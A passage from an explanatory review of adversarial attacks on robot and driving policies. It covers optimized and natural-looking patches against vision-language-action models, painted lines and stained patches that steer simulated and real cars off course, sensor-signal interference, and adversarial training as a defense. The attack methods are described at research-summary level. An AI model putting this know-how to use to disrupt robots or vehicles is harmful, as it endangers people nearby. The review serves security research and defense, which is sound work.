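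The paper also calls its attacker "gray-box", but the attacker optimizes the patch through the model and reads the model's attention weights. This is close to white-box access under the definitions used for Kalra and colleagues' experiments. The attack reduces what the attacker has to see, but the attacker still needs to know almost as much about the model.

On the Long tasks, the direction of movement usually changed by 30 to 60 degrees in the first frame with the patch. That is enough to make a robot miss a nearby cup it is reaching for. But when the robot is moving through open space, some demonstrators may well have chosen directions that differed by that much.

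### Ordinary-looking pictures and black-box access

Most optimized patches look like colorful noise, which a worker would probably notice. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) start from an ordinary picture instead. They partly cover it with noise, then use a pretrained image generator to remove the noise step by step. At each step they adjust the picture toward one that makes the robot perform a chosen action, while the generator keeps it looking fairly natural.

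An attacker who has the VLA's weights can use the gradient to adjust the patch. A black-box attacker, who lacks the weights, instead tries 2,048 random variations at each step, records the model's action for each, and moves away from the variations that gave the worst results. One hundred updates take about 205,000 queries. The black-box attacker therefore needs a way to submit images to the model and read its actions, which may not be possible with a robot on a factory floor.

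Han and colleagues tested patch attacks on the LIBERO tasks against OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a model that predicts tokens for a whole stretch of motion. When the attackers had white-box access, both models failed every simulated run. With only black-box access, the attackers still made π0-FAST fail every time, while OpenVLA failed 86.0 percent of the time, or 79.3 percent when they made the patch from real recordings. The number of queries matters, as the failure rate was only 49 percent when the attackers used 128 variations per update.

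A separate test, with 100 runs for each group of tasks, used the attack to try to make OpenVLA stand still. The robot stood still at 82.0 percent of steps with white-box access, 67.3 percent with black-box access, and 25.0 percent with no patch. A person might pause briefly, but probably wouldn't stay still for most of the task next to an ordinary-looking picture.

Larger patches are much more effective. On the Spatial tasks, white-box patches covering 1 percent of the image or less had only a modest effect. The failure rate was 77 percent when the patch covered 2 percent of the image and 99 percent when it covered 5 percent.

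### One object for many tasks and models

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, replaced the flat patch with a textured ball, 3 centimeters in radius, that works from any side. They optimized it without gradients for π0 and RDT, a diffusion-based VLA with 1.2 billion weights. The method estimates the slope of the loss from two trials:

$$\nabla L\approx\frac{L(P+c\Delta)-L(P-c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta$$

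P is the texture, c is a small step, and Δ contains a random +1 or −1 for every color value. The robot performs the task once with the texture P + cΔ and once with P − cΔ, and the difference in outcome shows which change does more harm. The texture has 49,152 color values, so an estimate from one pair of runs is very noisy. The optimization took about a week on one graphics card.

The researchers tested the ball in a simulator on 13 two-armed tasks, such as opening a laptop, and averaged each result over ten random seeds. On a clean table, average success fell from about 60 to 27 percent for RDT and from 77 to 37 percent for π0. With random lighting and other objects on the table, it fell from about a third to 2 percent for both. When only one of the three cameras could see the ball, success still fell, but by only 14 to 19 points.

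In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to make a patch that works on policies the attacker has never had access to. They placed a 25-centimeter square under the first movable object mentioned in the instruction and computed how it would look to the side and wrist cameras, including which parts objects would hide. They therefore didn't need separate patches, as Xu and colleagues did. They optimized the patch to change the hidden vectors just before the action output of FastWAM, a "world action model", which is a type of model that combines action generation with predictions of how the scene will change.

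They tested the patch on five policies, with 100 runs per group of LIBERO tasks. The better of two versions reduced FastWAM's average success rate from 95.5 to 32.5 percent. It also reduced the success rate of LaWAM, another world action model, from 99.0 to 36.8 percent, although they did not use LaWAM's weights. An earlier universal patch, UPA-RFAS, transferred much less well in the same test, leaving LaWAM with a success rate of 81.0 percent.

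Liu and colleagues also report that an attacker can choose which object the robot will mishandle by moving the same patch under that object, without optimizing the patch again. This gives the attacker some control, but less than choosing an action or a destination would.

### What happened on real robots

Xiaofei Wang and colleagues report the strongest physical result with a stated number of trials. They printed their patch as an 18-centimeter square and mounted it in the workspace facing the overhead camera of a ROKAE arm running OpenVLA. The arm's success rate fell from 72 to 12 percent at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58 to 8 percent at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another. With 50 trials per condition, these drops are far too large to be due to chance. However, they ran no trials with a random or plain patch, so some of the drop may come from having an unfamiliar square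 in view.

Taowen Wang and colleagues tested a UADA patch on a UR10e arm with one webcam. Over 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, the attack succeeded slightly more than 43 percent of the time. The paper gives no failure rate without the patch. On the ROKAE arm, OpenVLA failed 28 and 42 percent of its trials without a patch, so ordinary failures could account for much of the 43 percent. The introduction calls the 43 percent a rise in the failure rate, but it also calls the simulated 100 percent a rise, and that figure is a total, so the 43 percent may be one too.

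Yang and colleagues put their ball in front of a real two-armed Aloha robot. Average success over five tasks fell from 43.2 to 17.6 percent for RDT and from 60.2 to 28.4 percent for π0. They don't state the number of trials. They also didn't test a plain ball, and that omission is more serious than it would be for a flat patch, because a ball 6 centimeters across can get in the arm's way or hide an object from a camera.

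Han and colleagues report a demonstration but no success rates. A Franka arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket when someone placed the printed patch in view of its camera. The arm stopped, resumed when the person removed the patch, and stopped again when the person put it back. This is good evidence that the printed object caused the arm to stop. Repeating the sequence with an ordinary picture would have shown whether the pattern mattered.

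### How much harm does an arbitrary patch do?

The simulated experiments include the comparison that these physical trials lack. The table shows failure rates in percent, averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks. The arbitrary patch was an ordinary picture in Han and colleagues' experiments and random in the others. The last column gives the failure rate under each study's strongest white-box patch, with two exceptions. For LaWAM, it gives the rate under the transferred patch. For Xu and colleagues' models, the attacker used only the encoders' weights.

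| Study | Model | No patch | Arbitrary patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taowen Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA | 23.5 | 28.3 | 100 |
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100 |
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | π0 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 |
| Han and colleagues | OpenVLA | 23.5 | 39.5 | 100 |
| Han and colleagues | π0-FAST | 14.5 | 20.8 | 100 |
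| Liu and colleagues | FastWAM | 4.5 | 37.8 | 67.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | LaWAM | 1.0 | 7.8 | 63.3 |

An arbitrary patch accounts for about 6 to 53 percent of the increase in failures. Optimizing the patch adds at least 26 percentage points to the failure rate in every row, which is strong evidence that the pattern matters in simulation.

The arbitrary patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate by about 5 points in one study and 21 in another, on the same tasks and with patches of apparently the same size. Taowen Wang and colleagues chose locations that left every object visible, which may explain much of the difference. Han and colleagues' success rates for OpenVLA without a patch match that earlier study's to the decimal in every group of tasks. They may have copied these rates, in which case the 16-point effect of their ordinary picture depends on a baseline from a different experiment.

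Averages can also obscure tasks on which optimizing the patch made no difference. On the Spatial tasks, FastWAM succeeded 55 percent of the time with a random patch and 58 percent with one of Liu and colleagues' two optimized patches. With the other, it succeeded 49 percent of the time, but with 100 runs, that difference from the random patch could easily be chance. Placing a 25-centimeter square under the target object was apparently disruptive enough without optimization.

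A physical trial without a control patch can't separate the effect of the optimized pattern from the effect of placing any patch in the scene. If the ROKAE arm had responded to a random square as FastWAM did, more than half of its 50- to 60-point losses would have occurred without the optimized pattern. If it had responded as OpenVLA did in Taowen Wang and colleagues' tests, almost all of the loss would have come from that pattern.

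### Are larger models more robust than small policies?

The published tests do not show whether a model's size affects its vulnerability to patches. Patches of a similar size hurt some of Chen and colleagues' diffusion policies much less than others, while OpenVLA's success rate fell to zero or close to it. But the tasks, cameras, attack methods and patch locations were also different, and OpenVLA was less reliable to begin with.

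Comparisons within a single study are more useful. In Xu and colleagues' test, OpenVLA, the largest model, did worse than π0, which builds on a pretrained model with about three billion weights. They suspect the training data explains the difference, because π0 learned from wrist-camera images from the start, while OpenVLA-OFT added them late. Yang and colleagues' ball reduced the success rates of RDT and π0 on a clean table by about the same proportion, 54 and 52 percent, although π0 is more than twice the size of RDT. Two or three models with different designs are too few to reveal an effect of size.

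π0's better result against Xu and colleagues' patch may not mean much either. Han and colleagues' black-box attack made the closely related π0-FAST fail every simulated run. The way π0-FAST encodes actions could make it easier to attack, but a stronger attack on π0 could also produce the same result.

Pan and colleagues perturbed the whole image given to π0.5, another flow-matching model, on simulated LIBERO tasks. For each new action sequence, they optimized the perturbation against both the final actions and the velocities leading to them. A perturbation budget of 3/255 made the model fail almost every time. With 1/255, its success rate fell by 38 percentage points, compared with 17 for an attack on the final actions alone. Some of Chen and colleagues' diffusion policies survived a budget more than twice 3/255.

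The larger image may be part of the reason. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about seven times as many color values as one of 84 by 84. In the earlier linear example, an attacker could therefore shift the action about seven times as far if the weights were the same size. Training may lead to smaller weights in a larger network, so this argument shows only that a bigger model with higher-resolution images isn't automatically safer.

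Pretraining seems to help some models handle ordinary visual disturbances. LaWAM lost 7 points to a random patch and π0 lost 5, while one of Chen and colleagues' diffusion policies lost 74. This fits the original reason for optimism about VLAs, but the tasks differ here too, and the benefit does not extend to optimized patches. A fair test of model size would train one design at several sizes, with the same demonstrations, cameras and attacker effort for each.

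### Signals aimed at the sensor

A patch changes the scene in front of the camera. Light, sound and radio waves can instead disturb how a sensor turns what it detects into numbers, without adding an object to the scene.

Light is the simplest case. A bright beam can saturate part of an image, and a projector can add a pattern to a surface. Many inexpensive cameras record an image one row at a time, so a lamp that flickers faster than the camera completes a frame exposes some rows to more light than others. This creates bands in the image, even when the flicker is too fast for people to see.

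Sound can affect sensors that measure motion. Many accelerometers and gyroscopes contain a tiny mass on springs, and a tone near its natural frequency makes the mass vibrate as if the device were moving. A camera that uses these readings to stabilize its picture may then move its lens to correct for motion that never happened, which blurs the image. Electromagnetic interference affects the wiring, because a cable can act as an antenna. A strong radio signal then adds a small voltage to the measurement signal, and the electronics record the sum.

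These methods change the allowed set S in the attacker's problem described at the start. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels gives the attacker 7,500 color values to choose. With a flickering lamp, the attacker can choose only a few things, such as color, frequency and timing, and has to keep the equipment within range of a moving robot. Blinding a camera with a lamp is much easier than using the lamp to steer a robot.

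Signals can also affect inputs that a patch cannot. Most VLAs receive the robot's joint positions as well as images, and a false position reading could mislead the policy even if every camera image were correct. The patch experiments did not alter those readings, so they provide little evidence of how a VLA would respond to false ones.

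## Can markings on the road mislead cars that learned from human drivers?

Roads are open to anyone, whereas robot arms mostly work in places where the owner controls what is on the table. Roads also already carry so many cracks, skid marks and old lines that a few more may go unnoticed. In simulation, a pair of black lines on the road has made an imitation-trained car leave its lane or crash. Researchers have also misled the steering systems of real cars, but those systems mostly found the lane lines and steered between them rather than copying a driver.

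### Black lines in front of an imitation-trained car

Boloor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator and recorded how two driving networks responded. An extended paper, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, added a better search method and new goals. The researchers wanted a simple, unsuspicious-looking change to the physical scene that caused an actual driving error, such as a lane violation or a crash. Most earlier attacks had been measured only by wrong predictions on still images or a fixed set of views, which leaves out how the car's actions change what it sees next.

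They mainly attacked a driving policy that comes with the CARLA simulator. They say it was trained on human driving in the simulator. For each frame, the policy receives the camera image, the car's speed and a command (turn left, turn right, go straight or follow the lane), and it outputs steering, throttle and brake. It has no memory of earlier frames.

A few numbers describe each pattern. A single line has a position and an angle, two parallel lines also have a gap between them, and two independent lines each have their own position and angle. The researchers tested these patterns on a straight road and on smooth 90-degree left and right bends, where the car made few errors when the road was clean.

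The gradient methods described earlier don't apply directly, because they would require computing gradients through the simulator that links the painted lines to a crash. The lines stay in view for many frames, and each steering decision changes how they look in the next frame. The researchers had to test each pattern by letting the simulated car drive up to it, which took 20 to 40 seconds per run.

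### Finding a harmful pattern in few runs

Trying every pair of independent lines on a fairly coarse grid would take 12,960 runs. The researchers estimated that this would take about 45 days for one scenario on one graphics card, although by their own figure for the length of a run, it would take three to six days. They chose Bayesian optimization to reduce the number of runs.

This method fits a statistical model to the results so far. For every untried pattern, the model gives a predicted score and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. The search then picks the pattern with the highest expected improvement:

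$$u(\delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;f(\delta)-y_{\text{best}})\big]$$

Here δ is a pattern, f(δ) is its unknown score, and y_best is the highest score so far. Suppose the best score is 10. A pattern that is certain to score 11 has an expected improvement of 1. A pattern that is equally likely to score 4 or 16 has an expected improvement of 3, so the search tries it first, even though its average score is 10. In each scenario, the researchers tested 400 random patterns and then 600 selected using this method.

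The search also needs a score that rises gradually as an attack gets closer to working. A crash either happens or doesn't, so a list of crashes contains no information about which of the failed patterns nearly succeeded. The researchers compared three substitutes, where θ is the steering angle in each frame, p is the car's position, and a superscript 0 marks the values from a run on the clean road:

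- The steering sum, Σθ, is large when the car steers right for most of the run. To push the car left, the search makes it as small as possible.
- The absolute steering difference, Σ|θ − θ⁰|, adds up how far each steering angle is from the angle on the clean road, in either direction.
- The path deviation, ‖p − p⁰‖, measures how far the car's path moves from its path on the clean road.

The table shows the percentage of 600 runs that ended in each outcome. The last three columns overlap because a car that collides has usually already crossed the opposite lane and left the road.

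| Road | Objective | Safe | Opposite lane | Off the road | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bend | Steering sum | 18.2 | 81.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Left bend | Path deviation | 64.6 | 35.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Left bend | Absolute difference | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight | Steering sum | 99.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight | Path deviation | 23.8 | 76.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Straight | Absolute difference | 22.7 | 77.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
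| Right bend | Steering sum | 72.2 | 24.5 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| Right bend | Path deviation | 57.2 | 40.2 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| Right bend | Absolute difference | 0 | 100 | 99.2 | 95.2 |

These are shares of the patterns the search tried, and the search concentrates on patterns similar to those that already worked. Many of the runs behind the 95.2 percent may have used slight variations on one successful pattern, so the figure isn't the chance that a black line at a right bend will cause a collision. The collision rate for the same car at the same bend was ten times lower when the search used the steering sum, so the percentages depend on the search at least as much as on the car.

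The table does show that harmful patterns exist on all three roads and that a modest search finds many of them. The right bend was by far the most dangerous. At the left bend, the car often crossed into the opposite lane but never collided with anything.

### Why the steering sum is a poor guide

On the straight road, searching with the steering sum found almost nothing, even though it seems the natural choice for an attacker who wants the car to veer off. This happened because the car steered to correct its course. If a pattern makes the car steer 10 degrees left for five frames, and the car then steers 10 degrees right for five frames to get back, the steering sum is zero, the same as if the car had driven straight. The absolute difference is 100 degrees, so a search that uses it keeps exploring similar patterns.

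The researchers attribute the recovery to training that randomly shifted the car's starting position, much like the recovery data described earlier. That training made successful attacks harder to detect from the steering sum, but it did not prevent them. With the better objective, the car still entered the opposite lane in 77.3 percent of runs on the straight road.

At the left bend, a successful pattern changed the throttle as well as the steering. The car sped up and got farther along its route, and its steering sum was close to that of an unsuccessful attack.

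The absolute difference treats left and right alike, so an attacker who uses it can make the car veer off course but can't choose which side it veers toward.

A defender could make the same mistake as the attacker. An engineer who used the steering sum to test this car on the straight road would have found 99 percent of the patterns harmless and might have concluded the car was safe there.

### Sending the car down a different road

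The extended paper also describes hijacking, in which the lines make the car take the attacker's chosen turn at a junction. The researchers first changed the car's command, for example from "go straight" to "turn right", and recorded how it steered. They then restored the original command and searched for lines that made the car steer the same way. A run counted as a success only if the car took the attacker's route without a collision or other infraction.

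| Commanded route | Attacker's route | Successful (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Straight | 25.9 |
| Left | Straight | 23.7 |
| Straight | Right | 14.8 |
| Left | Right | 14.3 |
| Right | Left | 1.4 |
| Straight | Left | 0 |

These are presumably also shares of the patterns tried. An attacker needs only one pattern that works, so even 1.4 percent is enough to hijack a car at that junction, provided the pattern works again when the car comes back. The figures also leave out runs in which the lines made the car crash or leave its lane on the way to the wrong road.

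Hijacking is an unusual case of a car departing from what human drivers would do. On the attacker's route, the car drives roughly as it would have under a different command, and a bystander would see an ordinary turn. But the command is part of what the car observes, and a human demonstrator told to go straight would not have turned right, so every action along the route is wrong for the command the car was given.

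### Did the car take the lines for a curb?

To find out why the attack worked, the researchers took the 200 strongest activations in the fifth of the network's eight convolutional blocks and used a method called DeConvNet to reconstruct the parts of the image that had produced them.

At the right bend with a clean road, the reconstruction showed mainly the curve of the double yellow line, and the car steered right with a value of +0.58. With two black lines painted on the road, those lines dominated the reconstruction, and the car steered left with a value of −0.18. At an ordinary left bend with no attack, the curb stood out most, and the car steered left with a value of −0.24. Because the last two reconstructions looked alike, the researchers concluded that the network had probably treated the painted lines as a curb and steered away from them.

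The steering values are a clear example of a misplaced action. A value of −0.18 is close to what the policy normally outputs at a left bend, but it is in the wrong direction for a right bend.

The evidence for the curb is weaker. It comes from comparing pictures by eye, with one frame per case, and strong activations don't necessarily determine the steering. The collisions offer some support, because they came mostly from parallel lines rotated by 90 to 115 degrees, and smaller gaps worked slightly better than large ones, as one would expect if the lines had to resemble a particular object in a particular place. A more direct test would be to put a real curb where the lines were and check whether the steering changed in the same way.

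If the explanation is right, this attack differs from the earlier linear example, in which thousands of tiny changes add up. The network would be responding to a large, visible shape much as it learned to respond to a different object. More varied training data could help, as the researchers suggest, because the network could then learn that dark stripes on asphalt are not obstacles.

### What human drivers and a reward-trained car would do

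The researchers compare the lines to skid marks and claim that people could easily ignore them. This is probably true, but *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* reports no experiment with human drivers. Such an experiment would not be hard to run, since people could use a steering wheel to drive the same simulated roads with the same lines. It would also show whether people slow down, which the claim does not address.

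The lack of a test with human drivers hardly matters for the most harmful patterns. A person who saw two black stripes at a right bend might brake, but would almost certainly not turn left into the opposite lane. Such a test would matter more for patterns that moved the car only slightly over the center line, because people sometimes cut corners too.

The other car in these experiments learned by reinforcement learning, practicing in the simulator with a reward for good driving and no human examples. Boloor and colleagues found that some of the patterns made both cars commit infractions, and that the reward-trained car did worse, so the vulnerability doesn't come from imitation alone. But they tested only one car of each kind, and the reward-trained one also drove worse in unfamiliar surroundings without any attack, so the comparison doesn't show that imitation makes a car safer.

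### Newer driving models

Many driving networks now output a planned path for the next few seconds instead of a single steering angle. *Off the Rails*, whose attack on such planners was described earlier, also tested patches designed to work in many scenes. With these patches, DiffusionDrive's planned path came dangerously close to a collision in 22.8 percent of scenes, up from 4.9 percent, while other kinds of failure changed much less. The driving score of another planner, GTRS-Dense, fell by at most 3.3 percent.

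GTRS-Dense's score dropped substantially when the attackers could change the whole image, so the model is not robust in general, and the patch was probably too limited to do much harm. The paper calls these patches physical but tested them on recorded scenes from NAVSIM, not in a closed loop.

*ReasonBreak* (2026) reports closed-loop results for driving VLAs that write out their reasoning before they choose a path. Some of its attacks target the path and others target the reasoning. Successful attacks added about three or four collisions, depending on which part of the model they targeted. Alpamayo1.5 resisted the attacks better than the other models but often left the road even without one. When a drive is already unstable, an attack can replace one failure with another or even prevent one, so a small increase in failures is weak evidence of robustness. The same problem arose with implicit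 behavior cloning on robot arms.

The rest of the car's software can also counteract an attack. In the closed-loop tests of *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, built-in rules kept a car in its lane although its network directed it left. The car in the 2019 experiments had no such rules, and its network's output went straight to the controls. This may be one reason simple lines disrupted its driving so much.

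Such closed-loop tests are still rare in research on driving attacks, according to *AD²* (2026). In that paper's own tests in CARLA, disturbing only some of the camera frames made the driving significantly worse. The recent results confirm that newer models are vulnerable, but they don't show whether a simple marking on the road would harm them as much as it harmed the 2019 car.

### A stained road patch in front of openpilot

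openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to more than 80 car models by mounting a special dashcam. It keeps the car in the center of its lane. Engineers rate it as Level 2 on the industry's scale of driving automation, which, as Cao and colleagues explain, runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system controls both steering and speed, but a person has to stay alert and be ready to take over with little or no warning.

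*Dirty Road Can Attack* mostly tested the version from December 2019. In it, a network finds the lane lines in each camera frame, the software computes a path down the middle, and a controller turns the wheel to follow that path. The wheel can turn by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second, so if a car is traveling at 45 miles per hour, fooling the network for a single frame shifts it sideways by no more than 0.3 millimeters. An attack has to work for many frames in a row, while the car's own movement keeps changing the view.

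The attack uses a large patch that looks like a stained road repair. The researchers optimized the patch using recordings of real drives. At each step, they computed how the patch would change the steering, used equations of motion to find where the car would be next, and shifted the recorded image to match that position. The optimization could then account for the movement the patch caused.

This made the attack succeed more often. For comparison, they used the expectation-over-transformation method described earlier to optimize other patches for random shifts and viewing angles within one frame. With a 12-meter patch, their own method succeeded in 66 percent of the scenarios and the random-view method in none. With a 36-meter patch, the figures were 100 and 50 percent. The random views were unrelated to the patch's effect on the car, but in these scenarios each view depended on how well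 the attack had worked a moment before.

The main experiment used 40 ten-second clips of highways and local roads and tested two attacks on each, one steering the car left and one steering it right. An attack counted as successful if it moved the car to the lane line within 2.5 seconds, a distance of 0.735 meters on a highway and 0.285 meters on a local road. Between 97.5 and 100 percent of the attacks succeeded, depending on how faint the stains were, and they took about 0.9 seconds on average.

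### From a printed patch to a collision

Both the patch and the car's motion in that experiment were computer-generated. The researchers then tested more parts of the attack in the real world, but never all of them together.

| Test | Patch | Car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Added to the images | Simulated | Reached the lane line in 97.5 to 100 percent of scenarios |
| Scale model | Printed at 1:12 | None, but the real dashcam | Chose to steer 24.5° left, against 0.9° right without the patch |
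| Driving simulator | Added to the scene | Simulated | Hit a barrier or an oncoming truck every time |
| Toyota Camry | None | Real | Hit cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 runs, against 0 of 10 without the attack |

The scale-model test is good evidence that the patch still works after being printed and photographed. Openpilot chose to steer between 20 and 26 degrees to the left under 12 lighting conditions and from 45 camera positions. However, the camera stood still during these measurements, so they show how openpilot would steer at one moment but not where the car would end up.

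In the Camry test, the researchers replaced the network's output with a sequence of false lane lines recorded in the simulator instead of putting a patch on the road. They did this for safety and to avoid blocking the road. The test therefore shows what happens after openpilot's network has been fooled, in particular whether the car's other safety features step in. It doesn't show that a patch can make a real car crash.

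The car's safety features mostly failed to protect against the attack. The lane departure warning gave no warning because it relied on the same false lane lines. The collision warning sounded in only five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never engaged. The researchers suspect that Toyota had set the brake to engage only when a collision was almost certain, to avoid false alarms. Safety features protect against an attack only if they act early enough and use different information from the part under attack.

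The 2.5-second driver reaction time comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to recognize a hazard and at least 0.75 to act on it. The researchers consider this figure cautious because people who rely on automation react more slowly. They cite a simulator study in which 40 percent of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working. But the handbook's figure is for braking, and a driver whose hands are on the wheel might feel it turn and pull it back sooner. The take-over survey described earlier did not measure how quickly drivers could correct the steering once it went wrong.

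Changes to the software weaken the attack but don't prevent it. New patches made for two older versions of openpilot, whose networks had different designs, succeeded at least 90 percent of the time. A patch made for one version worked on another in 63 percent of cases on average. These results don't extend to versions released since 2020. The paper reports no reply from openpilot's developer.

### Stickers and projected lines in front of a Tesla

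Two other groups misled a real Tesla Model S without touching its software. Sato and Chen (2021) describe both tests in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*. One group put several small stickers on a stretch of road without a lane line, which led the car into the adjacent lane. The other used a drone to project false lane lines onto the road at night, and the car followed them. *Dirty Road Can Attack* attributes the sticker test to the Chinese company Tencent and adds that the stickers were white and covered less than 5 meters of road.

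Neither account gives the number of trials, so the tests show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. Both involved a Level 2 system, where the driver is supposed to correct such errors.

The missing lane line probably mattered a great deal. The openpilot researchers drew a false white line on roads that already had markings, and chose the most harmful position for it. The attack succeeded in 2.5 percent of scenarios when the line was confined to 12 meters of road and in 54 percent when it could extend over 36 meters. A car that sees a short false line can still follow the real ones if they are visible, but on an unmarked road, stickers may be the only thing that looks like a line.

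It is also less clear here than with the black lines that the car behaved differently from how a human driver would. Drivers use lane lines to decide where to go, so a person driving at night might well follow a bright, complete line, at least until it led somewhere dangerous. In that case, the projection would have misled a person too, and the car's behavior would be wrong for the road but normal given what it could see. A few small stickers are much less likely to mislead a person.

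Sato and Chen compared four networks that find lane lines in different ways. They measured accuracy as the share of points on a detected line that lay within 20 pixels of the true line. On clean roads, accuracy ranged from 72 to 94 percent. A stained patch made using the network's weights reduced it to between 36 and 58 percent. Against three of the four networks, an attacker without the weights did better by drawing a single line than by using a stained patch. A line is also much easier to put on a road, which makes this result worrying in practice.

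They then connected each network to openpilot's steering and simulated the car's path. The network that was most robust when measured by accuracy could be the least robust when it had to steer. Accuracy counts every point on a line equally, but errors close to the car affect steering more than errors far ahead. If both detected lines run parallel to the real ones, the car can stay in its lane even when the detected lines are more than 20 pixels off.

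### Which of these cars imitate people?

An attack's relevance to imitation depends on what the network learned to copy. A lane detector learns from images in which the correct lines have been marked, usually by people. It copies these labels rather than human driving, so this is not behavior cloning.

| System | What it learned to match | Imitates human drivers? |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA's imitation policy | A driver's steering, throttle and brake | At least partly |
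| CARLA's reward-trained driver | Nothing; it maximized a reward | No |
| TransFuser | The driving of a rule-based program | No |
| openpilot, 2019 | Lane lines and a driving path | At most partly |
| Tesla Model S, about 2019 | Lane lines | Not in the part under attack |

In the clearest case, a car mistook black lines for a curb, but that car may not have learned mainly from human drivers. The researchers say that CARLA's imitation policy, which drove the car, learned from human driving. But if it is the policy described earlier, from the paper that introduced CARLA, it learned mostly by copying a program.

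TransFuser, a driving model attacked in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), learned from a program rather than a human driver. Programs that provide demonstrations in a simulator often read the positions of the road and other cars directly from the simulator's data, without using images. Paint on the road would not change how such a program drives, so any reaction the model has to the paint departs from what it was shown. If the demonstrator were human, some reaction, such as slowing down, might be normal.

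openpilot's network is a mixture. Besides the left and right lane lines, it predicts a driving path, and the software averages this path with the center of the lane, giving more weight to whichever the network is more confident about. If the developer trained the path on the routes that human drivers took, then that output is a form of imitation. The researchers designed their patch to bend the path computed from the lane lines, so its success is mainly evidence about lane detection.

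The Tesla tests have even less to do with imitation learning. Sato and Chen cite a reverse-engineering study which found that the Model S classified each pixel as part of a lane line or not. Stickers that fool such a network cause a perception error, and ordinary control software then acts on that error.

A cloned policy also has to find the road in the image, even though nobody trains it specifically to detect lane lines, so it may well make the same errors. It has no separate lane-detection step that engineers could check against a map or a second sensor. None of these studies tested a marking on a real road with a car that had learned to steer by copying people.

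## Can a policy be trained to resist altered observations?

Training a policy on attacked images makes it harder to fool, but the protection found so far is narrow. One robot model that had learned to withstand a certain kind of patch still failed almost every time against another kind. Attackers also regained much of their success when they made new patches for the defended model.

### Training on the worst image

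Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the training loop. For a cloned policy, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\pi_\theta(o+\delta),\,a)\Big]$$

The maximum is the attacker's problem described earlier. The minimum is ordinary behavior cloning, but on the images that the attacker produces.

Each training step starts with a batch of recorded images and the demonstrators' actions. The program holds the weights fixed and runs a few steps of projected gradient descent on each image to find a perturbation that makes the policy's error large. It then updates the weights to move the policy's output for each altered image closer to the demonstrator's action. It discards the perturbations because the updated weights are vulnerable to different ones. With five descent steps per image, each update takes six forward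 and backward passes through the network instead of one.

The search finds a harmful perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so a low error during training doesn't prove the policy would withstand a more thorough attacker.

In the earlier example of the motionless wall, ordinary training hardly changed the leftover weights of ±0.001. Under adversarial training with a budget of 0.03, the worst perturbation shifts the action by 0.64, and the gradient on each weight rises to about 0.04. With a learning rate of 0.001, each update removes about 4 percent of what remains of each weight. After 100 updates, only about 2 percent is left, provided the constant term keeps the error on clean images at zero.

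### Random noise and recovery data

Suppose the program randomly adds or subtracts the full 0.03 at every input instead of searching for the worst signs. Most of the changes cancel, and the gradient on each leftover weight is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is weaker than the adversarial gradient by a factor of 21,168, the number of inputs. Noise pushes the weights in the right direction, but it would need about two million updates to do what the search does in 100. If a weight is even slightly useful on clean images, that weak push may never outweigh the benefit of keeping it.

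Training on recovery data also fails to make a policy resistant, because the data contain no altered images. An attacker can search for effective alterations to the new images just as well as to the old ones.

Recovery data might even help an attacker. A car that has learned sharp corrections will make one whenever the image looks as if the car has drifted, so an attacker can try to produce such an image while the car is in the middle of its lane.

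### When the demonstrator's action stops being right

Adversarial training labels every altered image with the action the demonstrator took for the original. This labeling is safe if people can't see the change. Even if the change would mislead a person, the label is still the action people take in the real scene. The trained policy could therefore become harder to mislead than a person, if the altered image still contains enough information about that scene.

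The assumption fails when the allowed changes can turn one real scene into another that calls for a different action. The training set then contains nearly identical images with different action labels, and the policy can only learn a compromise between them.

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) used a colored spotlight to disrupt SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, and searched for the most harmful color, brightness, height and beam width. In simulation, the best spotlight reduced SmolVLA's success on the LIBERO Object tasks from 89.4 percent to zero. They then trained a second copy of the model on images with random changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. It succeeded 89.8 percent of the time in ordinary light and 93.2 percent under the optimized spotlight.

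The model trained on random colors had learned to ignore color, so this is not a complete defense. On grayscale camera images, it still succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, while the original model succeeded 10 percent of the time. The benchmark rarely requires a robot to tell two objects apart by color alone, so ignoring color didn't lower the model's scores.

It did appear on a real robot arm instructed to pick up either a red or a blue ball. The table gives success rates in percent, each over 80 trials.

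| Training | Ordinary light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| No color changes | 78.8 | 21.3 |
| Random changes, including hue | 48.8 | 37.5 |
| Random changes, hue kept | 95.0 | 88.8 |

In ordinary light, the model trained with random hues got the right ball 39 times and failed 41 times. It took the wrong color in 37 of those failures, so its choice of color was about as accurate as chance. Changing the hue can turn a red ball blue in a training image, and the recorded action then no longer matches the instruction to pick up the red ball. Many of the training images had this mismatch, and keeping the hue fixed removed it.

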